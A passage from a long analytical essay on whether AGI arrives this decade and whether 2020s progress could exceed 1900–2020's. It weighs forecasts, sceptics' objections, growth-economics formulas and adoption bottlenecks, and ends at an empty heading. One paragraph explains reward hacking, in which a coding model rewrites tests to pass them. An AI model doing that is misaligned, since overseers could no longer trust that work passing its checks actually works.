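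His more general objection is better. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) argues that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but expects a new technology to take over whenever one levels off. Modis replies that successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Past data can't settle this, because the two kinds of curve barely differ early on. By Modis's calculation, an S-curve has covered 13% of its total growth before it falls 15% below the matching exponential.

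He also points out that the exponential pattern in his milestones implies more of them in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Kurzweil's estimate that the rate of progress doubles every ten years implies slower growth, but if the doubling were steady, 2025 would still bring about two-fifths as much progress as that century. That much progress in one year is very hard to believe, even with 2025's advances in AI.

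### Amodei's compressed century

The argument from AI research doesn't depend on past progress having accelerated. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. This is a higher bar than AGI. Amodei predicts that within five to ten years of powerful AI's arrival, biology and medicine will make the progress that human scientists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

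Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that a lack of ingenuity holds these discoveries back more than a lack of equipment. The same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets, and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI scientists could pursue many at once. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often.

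He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and scientists have to run some experiments in sequence. The tenfold figure is his own judgement as someone who used to work in biology, and he calls his predictions educated guesses. The figure also covers only biology and neuroscience, while the claim about this decade's progress covers technology in general. That includes transport, energy and construction, where a new idea may require a lot of concrete and steel before it has any effect.

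### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to calculate AI's effect on technology as a whole. They illustrate a tenfold acceleration by imagining the discoveries of 1925–2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. People would first walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. They then ask how much extra research effort such a decade would require and whether AI could supply it.

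For the first step they use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A / A$ is its growth rate, $S$ is total research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The paper sets $\lambda$ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 rather than 2, because some duplicate each other's work. It sets $\beta$ at 2.4, so progress gets harder as technology advances. When research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its historical rate, technology growth settles at $0.75 \times 4\% / 2.4 = 1.25\%$ a year.

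A century in a decade means ten times that rate. To reach it at once, research effort would have to jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Over ten years this comes to

$$21.5 \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620.$$

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that research effort must rise at least 600-fold in a decade.

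They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability also falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and by early 2025 a better model cost about four cents. Together these trends would let the number of AI workers of the same quality grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, so they describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster. They get that figure by dividing one annual percentage by the other, which exaggerates the contrast. AI effort still grows much faster when measured by doubling time, doubling about every two and a half months while human effort doubles about every 18 years, a difference of roughly 80 times.

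Even this growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little to it. That changes at what they call parity, when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. In their conservative scenario, AI companies have by then run out of electricity for larger training runs, and AI doesn't speed up its own development. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress. In the aggressive scenario, growth continues at 25-fold a year.

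Research needs laboratories and experiments as well as thought. To answer this objection, they raise the required increase from about 1,000-fold (their first estimate, rounded) to 10,000-fold. The increase in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger.

But the result depends heavily on the formula. In a footnote they consider an alternative, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, in which researchers soon run out of tasks they can do in parallel and must wait for experiments. A ten million-fold increase in effort then raises the growth rate of technology only from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about thirteenfold. This doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that with this formula "the case no longer seems clear". Past experience gives little guidance on which version is right. The estimate of $\beta$ comes from a period, starting in 1930, in which the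 world's research effort grew about twentyfold, and nobody has seen what happens when it grows ten thousandfold, let alone in ten years.

The same history is evidence against Kurzweil's law. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant during that twentyfold growth in research effort. Under Kurzweil's law, the rate should have doubled about nine times. The two arguments for the progress claim therefore can't simply reinforce each other, because Kurzweil's assumes that progress has been accelerating all along, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumes that it has been steady and needs AI to speed it up.

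### When the clock starts

Neither version of the argument from AI research is a prediction about the 2020s. Amodei's five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and even on that aggressive timeline he expected the full results between 2031 and 2036. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from 2026, he writes that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". The five to ten years would then begin in 2027 or 2028. At ten years of progress per year, biology might gain about 25 years' worth by the end of 2029.

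MacAskill and Moorhouse say their decade begins soon after parity, not in 2025, and that extra research could take a few years to produce new technology. The table below uses their formula to estimate how much of the progress would fall within the 2020s, assuming no such lag and no shortage of experiments. It measures progress in years' worth at the ordinary pace of 1.25%.

| Date of parity | Progress by the end of 2029 if AI effort grows 25-fold a year | Progress by the end of 2029 if AI effort grows fivefold a year |
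|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 97 years' worth | 22 years' worth |
| January 2028 | 31 years' worth | 8 years' worth |
| January 2029 | 4 years' worth | 2 years' worth |

None of these cases reaches the 113 years' worth of progress still needed if 2020–2026 matched the average pace of 1900–2020. The closest, at 97 years' worth, requires AI to be doing as much research as all the world's scientists by next month. Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's adjusted formula, that total would fall to about 45 if laboratories and equipment also stayed as they are now.

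The second row is a more realistic best case. The AI Futures Project's trend lines put a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and such a system only has to master AI research, not chemistry or medicine. With parity in January 2028 and 25-fold growth, the 2020s would end with about 39 years' worth of progress, a third of the 120 the claim requires. On the same assumptions, the total would pass 120 in early 2031.

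## The case that AGI will not arrive this decade

The arrival claim requires much less than the progress claim, but it still has prominent critics. Most of them accept that AI has become extraordinarily good at mathematics and programming. They think those subjects suit present methods unusually well, and that AI still lacks at least one ability that most other cognitive work requires. Because AGI has to do almost all cognitive work, they will be right if even one important gap remains until 2031.

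### Training works best on answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to grade what a model does. A program can check within seconds whether code passes its tests, but judging whether a company chose the right strategy takes longer. If the grading rule is careless, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests might rewrite the tests.

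In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026), Kruer argues that only a rigorous specification of success can prevent reward hacking, and that very few people know both their own subject and how to write such a specification. Specifying and checking work can also take more effort than doing it. Kruer estimates, anecdotally, that a typical processor project has about three engineers specifying and checking the design for every one who produces it. And in many projects, people discover what they want only while building it, so they can't write the specification first.

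On this view, the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI agents solved in September 2026, was the best possible kind of problem for AI. The theorem was already a precise specification that mathematicians had examined for decades, and the proof-checking program Lean is very hard to fool. Gary Marcus raised the same doubt in October, when OpenAI released many more mathematical results. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system behind them might be a real step toward AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method and failure rate for anyone to know.

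Benjamin Todd replies in the 80,000 Hours article that judging whether a strategy is good is easier than coming up with one, so AI can grade other AI's work where no automatic check exists. Skills learned in one area also carry over to others. For example, OpenAI's o1 got better at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. Todd also cites a New York Times test from March 2026, in which most people preferred AI writing to that of authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. The hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin said in January that AI's work was "all garbage" after the first few sentences. By May he was saying that agents did in hours or days what had taken staff with finance doctorates weeks or months.

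This objection predicts that AI will succeed in mathematics, so success there does not refute it. The evidence from writing and finance weakens it, though a reader's preference is a poor test of a long piece of work and Griffin's remark is one executive's impression. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains about people who respond to every AI achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted it, then name some other feat that would really impress them. Some of that criticism applies to Kruer, who was writing a week after the Navier–Stokes result, but Kruer's argument identifies the kinds of work that should stay hard, so later evidence could prove it wrong.

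### Models do not learn on the job

A good employee becomes more valuable over their first year, mostly by learning about the firm, its customers and their colleagues. A language model's internal numbers, however, normally stay fixed once training ends. It loses what it worked out in earlier tasks unless it has kept notes or the earlier work still fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Models also need far more examples than people do to master a new skill.

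The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that AI will not be able to learn most jobs until it can keep learning as it works and learn from much less data, which he thought would take a bigger breakthrough than the usual improvements. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, had made a similar argument on Patel's podcast that September. Marcus reports in *the last few months have been devastating* that Sutton also thanked him for his criticisms of language models and agreed with them. Sutton's agreement surprised people because supporters of scaling up AI models had long favoured his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which says that general methods with more computation beat hand-built expertise.

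AI may not have to learn the way people do. Todd suggests that more pretraining and longer context windows might together be enough. A model that can reread a year of a company's emails before each task doesn't need to remember them. GPT-6 Astra also scored almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which shows that a model can learn during a task, though a job requires much more learning than a game.

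This objection still largely holds in 2026. When Todd updated his article in October, he still listed the inability to learn from small amounts of data, or to keep learning after training, among the biggest weaknesses of current systems. He expects researchers to work on it for that reason. A solution could come suddenly, as reasoning did in 2024, so it is very hard to predict when this gap will close.

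### They lack a reliable model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist and then left to start AMI Labs with a reported $1 billion. He thinks language models are useful but will never reach real intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his July 2026 argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

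Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports a fuller version of LeCun's argument from October. LeCun pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can fully drive itself, though a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice. He thinks language was the easy part. Models that predict the next word do well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but most information about the real world is much less predictable. He wants AI to have a world model that lets it imagine an action, predict the resulting state of the world, and use that prediction to choose what to do. AMI's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract summary of what will happen and ignores unpredictable details.

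LeCun has underestimated language models before. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a few months GPT-3.5 often got this right, and GPT-4 did so easily. He has also brought his AGI forecast forward. In 2025 he said that AGI was "several years" away and might not take decades. He still expects gradual progress and no sudden superhuman AI. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, says he argued in October that, outside mathematics and software, AI only reproduces what people already know.

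The lack of capable robots is weak evidence against AGI arriving this decade, because AGI only has to do cognitive work. LeCun's argument is more relevant where he extends it to the digital world, since an office agent also needs to predict the effects of its actions. The 2026 evidence is against him here. Astra descends from the language models that LeCun calls a dead end and does not use his new design, yet ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI tests, reported that it built the most precise symbolic model of unfamiliar environments the organization had seen. Marcus, who had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said the key question was how robust the ability is.

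Marcus's point about the physical world still holds. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he expected household robots to remain mostly demonstrations this year. That would count heavily against the claim that this decade's progress will exceed that of 1900–2020, because such progress would have to change factories and laboratories as well as offices.

### Success on tidy tasks may not carry over

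Someone who writes a test question supplies the relevant information and decides what will count as finished. Jobs are rarely like that. Todd, setting out what he considers the best case against his own view, notes that software engineers spend much of their time working out what to build, coordinating with others and making sense of enormous bodies of code. If writing code is half the job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output rises by a factor of only

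$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8.$$

People would still limit how fast the work gets done, however good AI became at its half. As some evidence of this, Kruer points out that software firms still hire engineers from the bottom quarter of the profession, even though these engineers would score far lower on the usual benchmarks than the models they supervise.

Kruer also thinks models do well only on tasks close to those in their training, and that small changes to a familiar task can make them fail. François Chollet has worried about this for years, and created the ARC-AGI tests to see how AI copes with unfamiliar problems. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his 2024 criticism of the industry's fixation on language models, in which he said OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. In September 2026, however, ARC Prize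 reported that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. This is strong evidence against the idea that these models can't handle anything new. It is weaker evidence about how they handle messy work, and Marcus still expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

Andrej Karpathy, who once ran AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that agents were nowhere near good enough and that AGI was a decade away. Two months later he tried the latest coding agents and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." He had changed his mind about agents, but not necessarily about AGI, because he was talking about programming, which is among the most clearly defined kinds of work.

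The best reply to the objection is METR's finding that AI is improving at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks in its collection. If this is right, AI is behind on messy work but still improving at it. Sceptics could then be wrong about the rate of improvement and still be right that AGI won't arrive this decade, because the lag alone may be long enough. Suppose the longest messy project AI can finish is one-sixteenth as long as the longest tidy one, and both lengths double every four months. Messy work is then four doublings, or sixteen months, behind. The trend for tidy tasks reaches a working year in about October 2029, so AI would not finish messy projects of that length until about February 2031. With a hundredfold gap, the date would be around the end of 2031. Both gaps are invented, and nobody has measured the real one across ordinary jobs.

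### Each gain needs more input than the last

Scaling laws are usually good news for people who expect AGI soon, but they also describe diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in effective compute $E$ adds the same amount $b$ to ability, and effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, then

$$\text{ability} = a + b\,\log_{10} E, \qquad \text{gain per year} = b\,\log_{10} g.$$

The yearly gain depends on how fast the inputs grow. If they stopped growing, $g$ would be 1 and progress would stop, even if companies were spending trillions of dollars a year. In the same list, Marcus predicted that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns.

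Some evidence from 2025 supports the view that AGI will not arrive this decade. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) observed that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, without any very large jump in ability. But he also found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

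Whether returns look poor also depends on how one measures ability. If the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year, while Todd estimates that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore goes with tasks about seven times as long. That is not a poor return if a system that can do tasks seven times as long is worth close to seven times as much.

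Larger training runs have also continued to improve models. Todd reports that Anthropic's Mythos model scored well above the trend across a range of benchmarks, and that the leading explanation is a significantly larger pretraining run. Diminishing returns are a stronger argument against AGI arriving in the 2030s, when Todd expects the inputs to grow more slowly, than against AGI arriving in the next two years.

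### What researchers thought, and how long the sceptics expect it to take

Sceptics often cite a survey of 475 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

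The question was about a method rather than a date, so a researcher could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting somebody to invent continual learning in 2027 and AGI to follow in 2028. "Current approaches" is also vague. Training models to reason had only taken off the year before, and some respondents may have thought mainly of larger pretraining runs. The respondents were a small part of a very large field, and they answered before coding agents became widely useful or AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The result is decent evidence that most of these researchers thought something was missing in early 2025, but weak evidence of how long the missing part will take to find. A survey also can't settle the matter because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

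The sceptics' dates are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that Marcus told a Dubai conference in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027, which leaves 2028 and 2029 open. His reason was that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. LeCun's "several years", counted from 2025, could end before or after 2030, and Karpathy's decade would have ended in 2035. Todd thinks most of the technical obstacles can eventually be overcome, but that they could delay AGI until the late 2030s. Even a much shorter delay would push AGI past the 2020s.

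## The case that even very capable AI changes the world slowly

Other critics accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but they don't expect the rest of the world to keep up. In their view, a company could build AGI in 2028 and the hospitals, power stations and building sites of 2029 would still work much as they do now. AGI would then have arrived in the 2020s, but the decade's progress would not exceed that of 1900–2020. Computer scientists who study how technologies spread make one version of this argument, and economists who study growth make another.

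### Four stages, each with its own speed

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology," Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect its effects to be profound. They start from the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Their economic argument depends on how many things must happen before a better model changes society.

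*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process by which AI changes the world into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. People then learn to use the product, and finally organizations, laws and working habits change to take advantage of it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives individuals making simple apps as an example of the third stage and extreme personalization of software as an example of the fourth.

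Invention can be very fast when a computer can do all the testing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares DeepMind's AlphaZero, which surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars. When the essay appeared, Waymo's cars still could not take passengers on freeways or in snow after about twenty years of development, because the company had to test each improvement in painstaking field trials.

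The last stage can be even slower, because many people have to agree to change. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Factory electrification took decades for a similar reason. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

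Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months, often cited as proof that AI spreads much faster than electricity did, show only how quickly people could try the product. A year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes their original essay as saying that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use made up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

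These figures date from 2024 and 2025, and people now use AI much more. Narayanan and Kapoor's more durable point is that better AI does not remove limits outside the AI. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms still has to wait for a regulator, a construction crew or a patient's response to treatment. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be pretty much like 2025. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

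The two camps disagree less about the next three years than one might expect. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement they published in November 2025, allows that AI may still fail at routine real-world tasks in 2029 even as its economic impact becomes comparable to that of the internet. The internet was only one of many inventions of 1900–2020, so an impact of that size would fall far short of the progress made over the whole period.

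### The weakest link sets the pace

The arithmetic that limits a software engineer whose coding is only half the job applies to any process. Suppose a project takes ten months, with five spent on design and five on testing. If AI makes the design work instantaneous and leaves testing as it was, the project still takes five months, so it can never go more than twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share $s$ of the work by a factor $k$, the whole speeds up by

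$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}, \qquad \text{which approaches } \frac{1}{1-s} \text{ as } k \text{ grows without limit.}$$

To make a process ten times faster, AI must eliminate 90% of the time it takes. If technology advanced at its 1900–2020 average pace from 2020 to 2026, it would have to advance nearly 38 times as fast for the next three years for this decade's progress to exceed that of 1900–2020. That would mean eliminating more than 97% of the time between an idea and a working technology.

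The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, gives the historical evidence. Average American income has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. Growth has stayed at about that rate even though a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

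Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the argument into a model. The economy performs many tasks, all of them essential, and a number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If AI performs tasks that account for a share $s$ of the economy with infinite productivity, and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

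$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

When $\sigma$ is one half, this gives the same result as the ten-month project. The table shows what it gives for other values.

| Share of the economy that AI does infinitely well | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times the output | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
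| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use $\sigma = 0.3$. About two-thirds of national income goes to workers, and they suppose that half of this pays for work an AI could do on a computer, which gives the one-third figure. Unlimited free cognitive work would then make the economy less than a fifth larger. That seems far too low for a world with AGI, and it depends heavily on $\sigma$, as the table shows. At 0.75, the same automation more than triples output, and at 1 no task is essential and output becomes infinite. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, but free cognitive work would presumably produce better machines for the rest of the economy.

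Their full model includes that feedback. Automation leads to more ideas, which improve machines, which take over more tasks. In the slower of two scenarios, machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti accept that AI could cause an economic explosion but expect it to take decades.

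Even their faster scenario falls well short of making this decade's progress exceed that of 1900–2020. In that scenario, growth rises from 4.2% a year in 2020 to about 6% in 2030, which would make income per person about 1.7 times as high over the decade. Growth of 2% a year over 120 years makes it nearly eleven times as high.

Their historical evidence is weaker than the precise results suggest. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a method they call a "heroic measurement". From its answers, they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that gap shrinks to 0.1 points. They also based their model on data from decades in which no machine could do a scientist's job.

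Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues, in reply to Jones and Tonetti, that automation will come sooner than they are willing to imagine, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Such growth would make Jones and Tonetti's forecasts badly wrong, but the prediction is about the 2030s, so someone who accepts it can still think that progress in the 2020s will not exceed that of 1900–2020.

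### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

Before AI agents became useful, the best-known economic estimate came from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the savings on that work:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy.
2. Companies could profitably automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of the total.
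3. AI would save about 27% of the labour cost of each task, judging by experiments with writing and customer support.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on each would be about 14%.

The result is

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.53 \approx 0.0066,$$

a gain in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) of 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.5% because AI would find many of the remaining tasks harder. As Jones and Tonetti report, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

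The method is sound for a small, known improvement, but the inputs are from the AI of 2023. The 27% came from people using early chatbots, and the 23% from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu also left out any effect of AI on scientific discovery because he thought it unlikely to matter much within ten years. The estimate is therefore of very little use for predicting the effects of AGI. Its main value now is in showing that economists using the same method can reach estimates that differ tenfold.

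### What faster coding did to software

Researchers can now test the weak-link argument on software, an industry AI has already changed. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much output rose for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

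| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote about seventeen times as much code but released only 30% more software, because people still had to review the changes and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, including Apple's and Google's, more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps are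 poor or people have not found them yet.

This is good evidence that a huge gain at one stage can mostly disappear by the final stage. The release figures may understate the benefit, though, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, and AI tends to write a lot of them. In these figures, the gains at later stages also grow as AI improves. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all the tools together.

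### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Science matters more than app stores for the progress claim, and the same pattern has begun to appear there. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

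Saving seven hours a week is a lot for one tool, but it is a small speedup compared with what the progress claim requires. A scientist who can do a 45-hour week's work in 38 hours is about 1.2 times as productive. To be ten times as productive, the scientist would have to do it in four and a half hours.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that the same study found AI helps least where experiments are physical. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found something similar in the messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Even so, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though they had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers and were probably keener on AI than most.

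A growing backlog of hypotheses can make each experiment more valuable. If AI supplies a hundred plausible hypotheses instead of ten, scientists can test the best ten. But someone still has to work out which are best. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders. Google and OpenAI have a commercial reason to emphasize how much AI speeds up science, so their findings about what still slows research are more credible.

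### Trials and building sites

Drug trials are the clearest example of a slow step. In a study of drug development from 2011 to 2020, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, found that a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years to get from its first human trial to approval. Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, took 2.3 years; phase 2 took 3.6; phase 3, which tests the drug on many patients, took 3.3; and regulatory review took 1.3. Only about 8% of the drugs that entered phase 1 were approved.

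AI could greatly raise that 8% by choosing better drugs. This would produce many more medicines from the same number of trials, but it would not make each trial shorter. If AI designed a perfect drug this month and trials began in January 2027, approval would come in mid-2037 on the average schedule. Even if every stage took a third of the usual time, approval would not come until mid-2030.

Trials can go much faster than that. In 2020 the first Covid-19 vaccines reached patients less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies ran the phases in parallel, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed the data as it came in. The disease was also spreading so quickly that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers gave a clear answer within months. A treatment meant to slow Alzheimer's disease over several years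 cannot be tested that quickly, even if an AI designed it.

Construction times vary just as much. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. At the same pace, a factory begun in January 2027 would open in the second half of 2030. Elon Musk's company xAI said it took only 122 days in 2024 to set up its first large data centre in Memphis, but it used an existing building and chips that other companies had already made.

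### Could AI remove the slow steps by 2030?

The best reply to these arguments is that a sufficiently capable AI would speed up the slow steps too. Factory owners took decades to redesign their buildings around electric motors partly because they had to discover the new layout by trial and error. AGI could work out how to reorganize a laboratory or a company, write the software, and manage the change. Jones and Tonetti's model allows machines to find new ways of doing a task, but it bases the speed of that process on the past.

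Doing more research at once is the easiest part of this to achieve, and it would raise the total amount of research enormously, but it does not help much with a deadline. A thousand five-year trials that start together in 2028 still finish in 2033. The century-in-a-decade argument is about how much research gets done, so it can hold even if the first results take years to arrive, while the progress claim requires those results by the end of 2029.

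Simulation could remove some of the wait. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts protein shapes that used to take biologists months or years to determine in the laboratory. If AI could predict a drug's effects on a whole person as reliably, most human trials would become unnecessary. No AI can do this yet, and developers would have to check its predictions against real trials before regulators accepted them. Simulation works best where scientists already know the rules, as with chess, or have many measurements to learn from, as with proteins, but many discoveries are about things for which they have neither.

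Robots could run laboratories day and night and build more robots, which would directly ease the physical limit, but in the short run there are too few of them. If the world's stock of laboratory robots doubled every year, it would be eight times its present size at the end of 2029. That would be extraordinary growth for a manufacturing industry, but it would fall far short of a 38-fold acceleration, even if each added robot were as useful as the last.

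The best-supported reply to this case is that adoption is faster this time. Scientists took up AI within a few years rather than decades, and programmers did so even faster. But researchers have found new bottlenecks later in the work of both groups, which have been the most eager adopters. Scientists' quick adoption of AI does not make their cell cultures grow faster, and it does not force hospitals or grid operators to rebuild their systems.

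If AGI arrived in January 2028, it would have two years to act before the decade ended. It could transform mathematics and software in that time, because a computer can check much of the work. It could also produce many designs for drugs, materials and engines, and might get some of the drugs into early trials and some of the materials into prototypes. But the achievements of 1900–2020 include antibiotics that cured people and aircraft that flew. The 2020s could surpass them only if unbuilt and untested designs counted as much as working technology, or if almost every physical step sped up within months of AGI's arrival.

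## What measurements of AI ability show

If AI keeps improving as fast as it has on tests of software engineering and mathematics, by the end of 2029 it will be doing projects that take people years. AI still falls short of a competent employee on work that needs judgement, and there are too few tests of such work to establish a trend. Whether the measurements suggest AGI before 2030 therefore depends on how well success in software and mathematics predicts success at everything else.

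### How METR builds a time horizon

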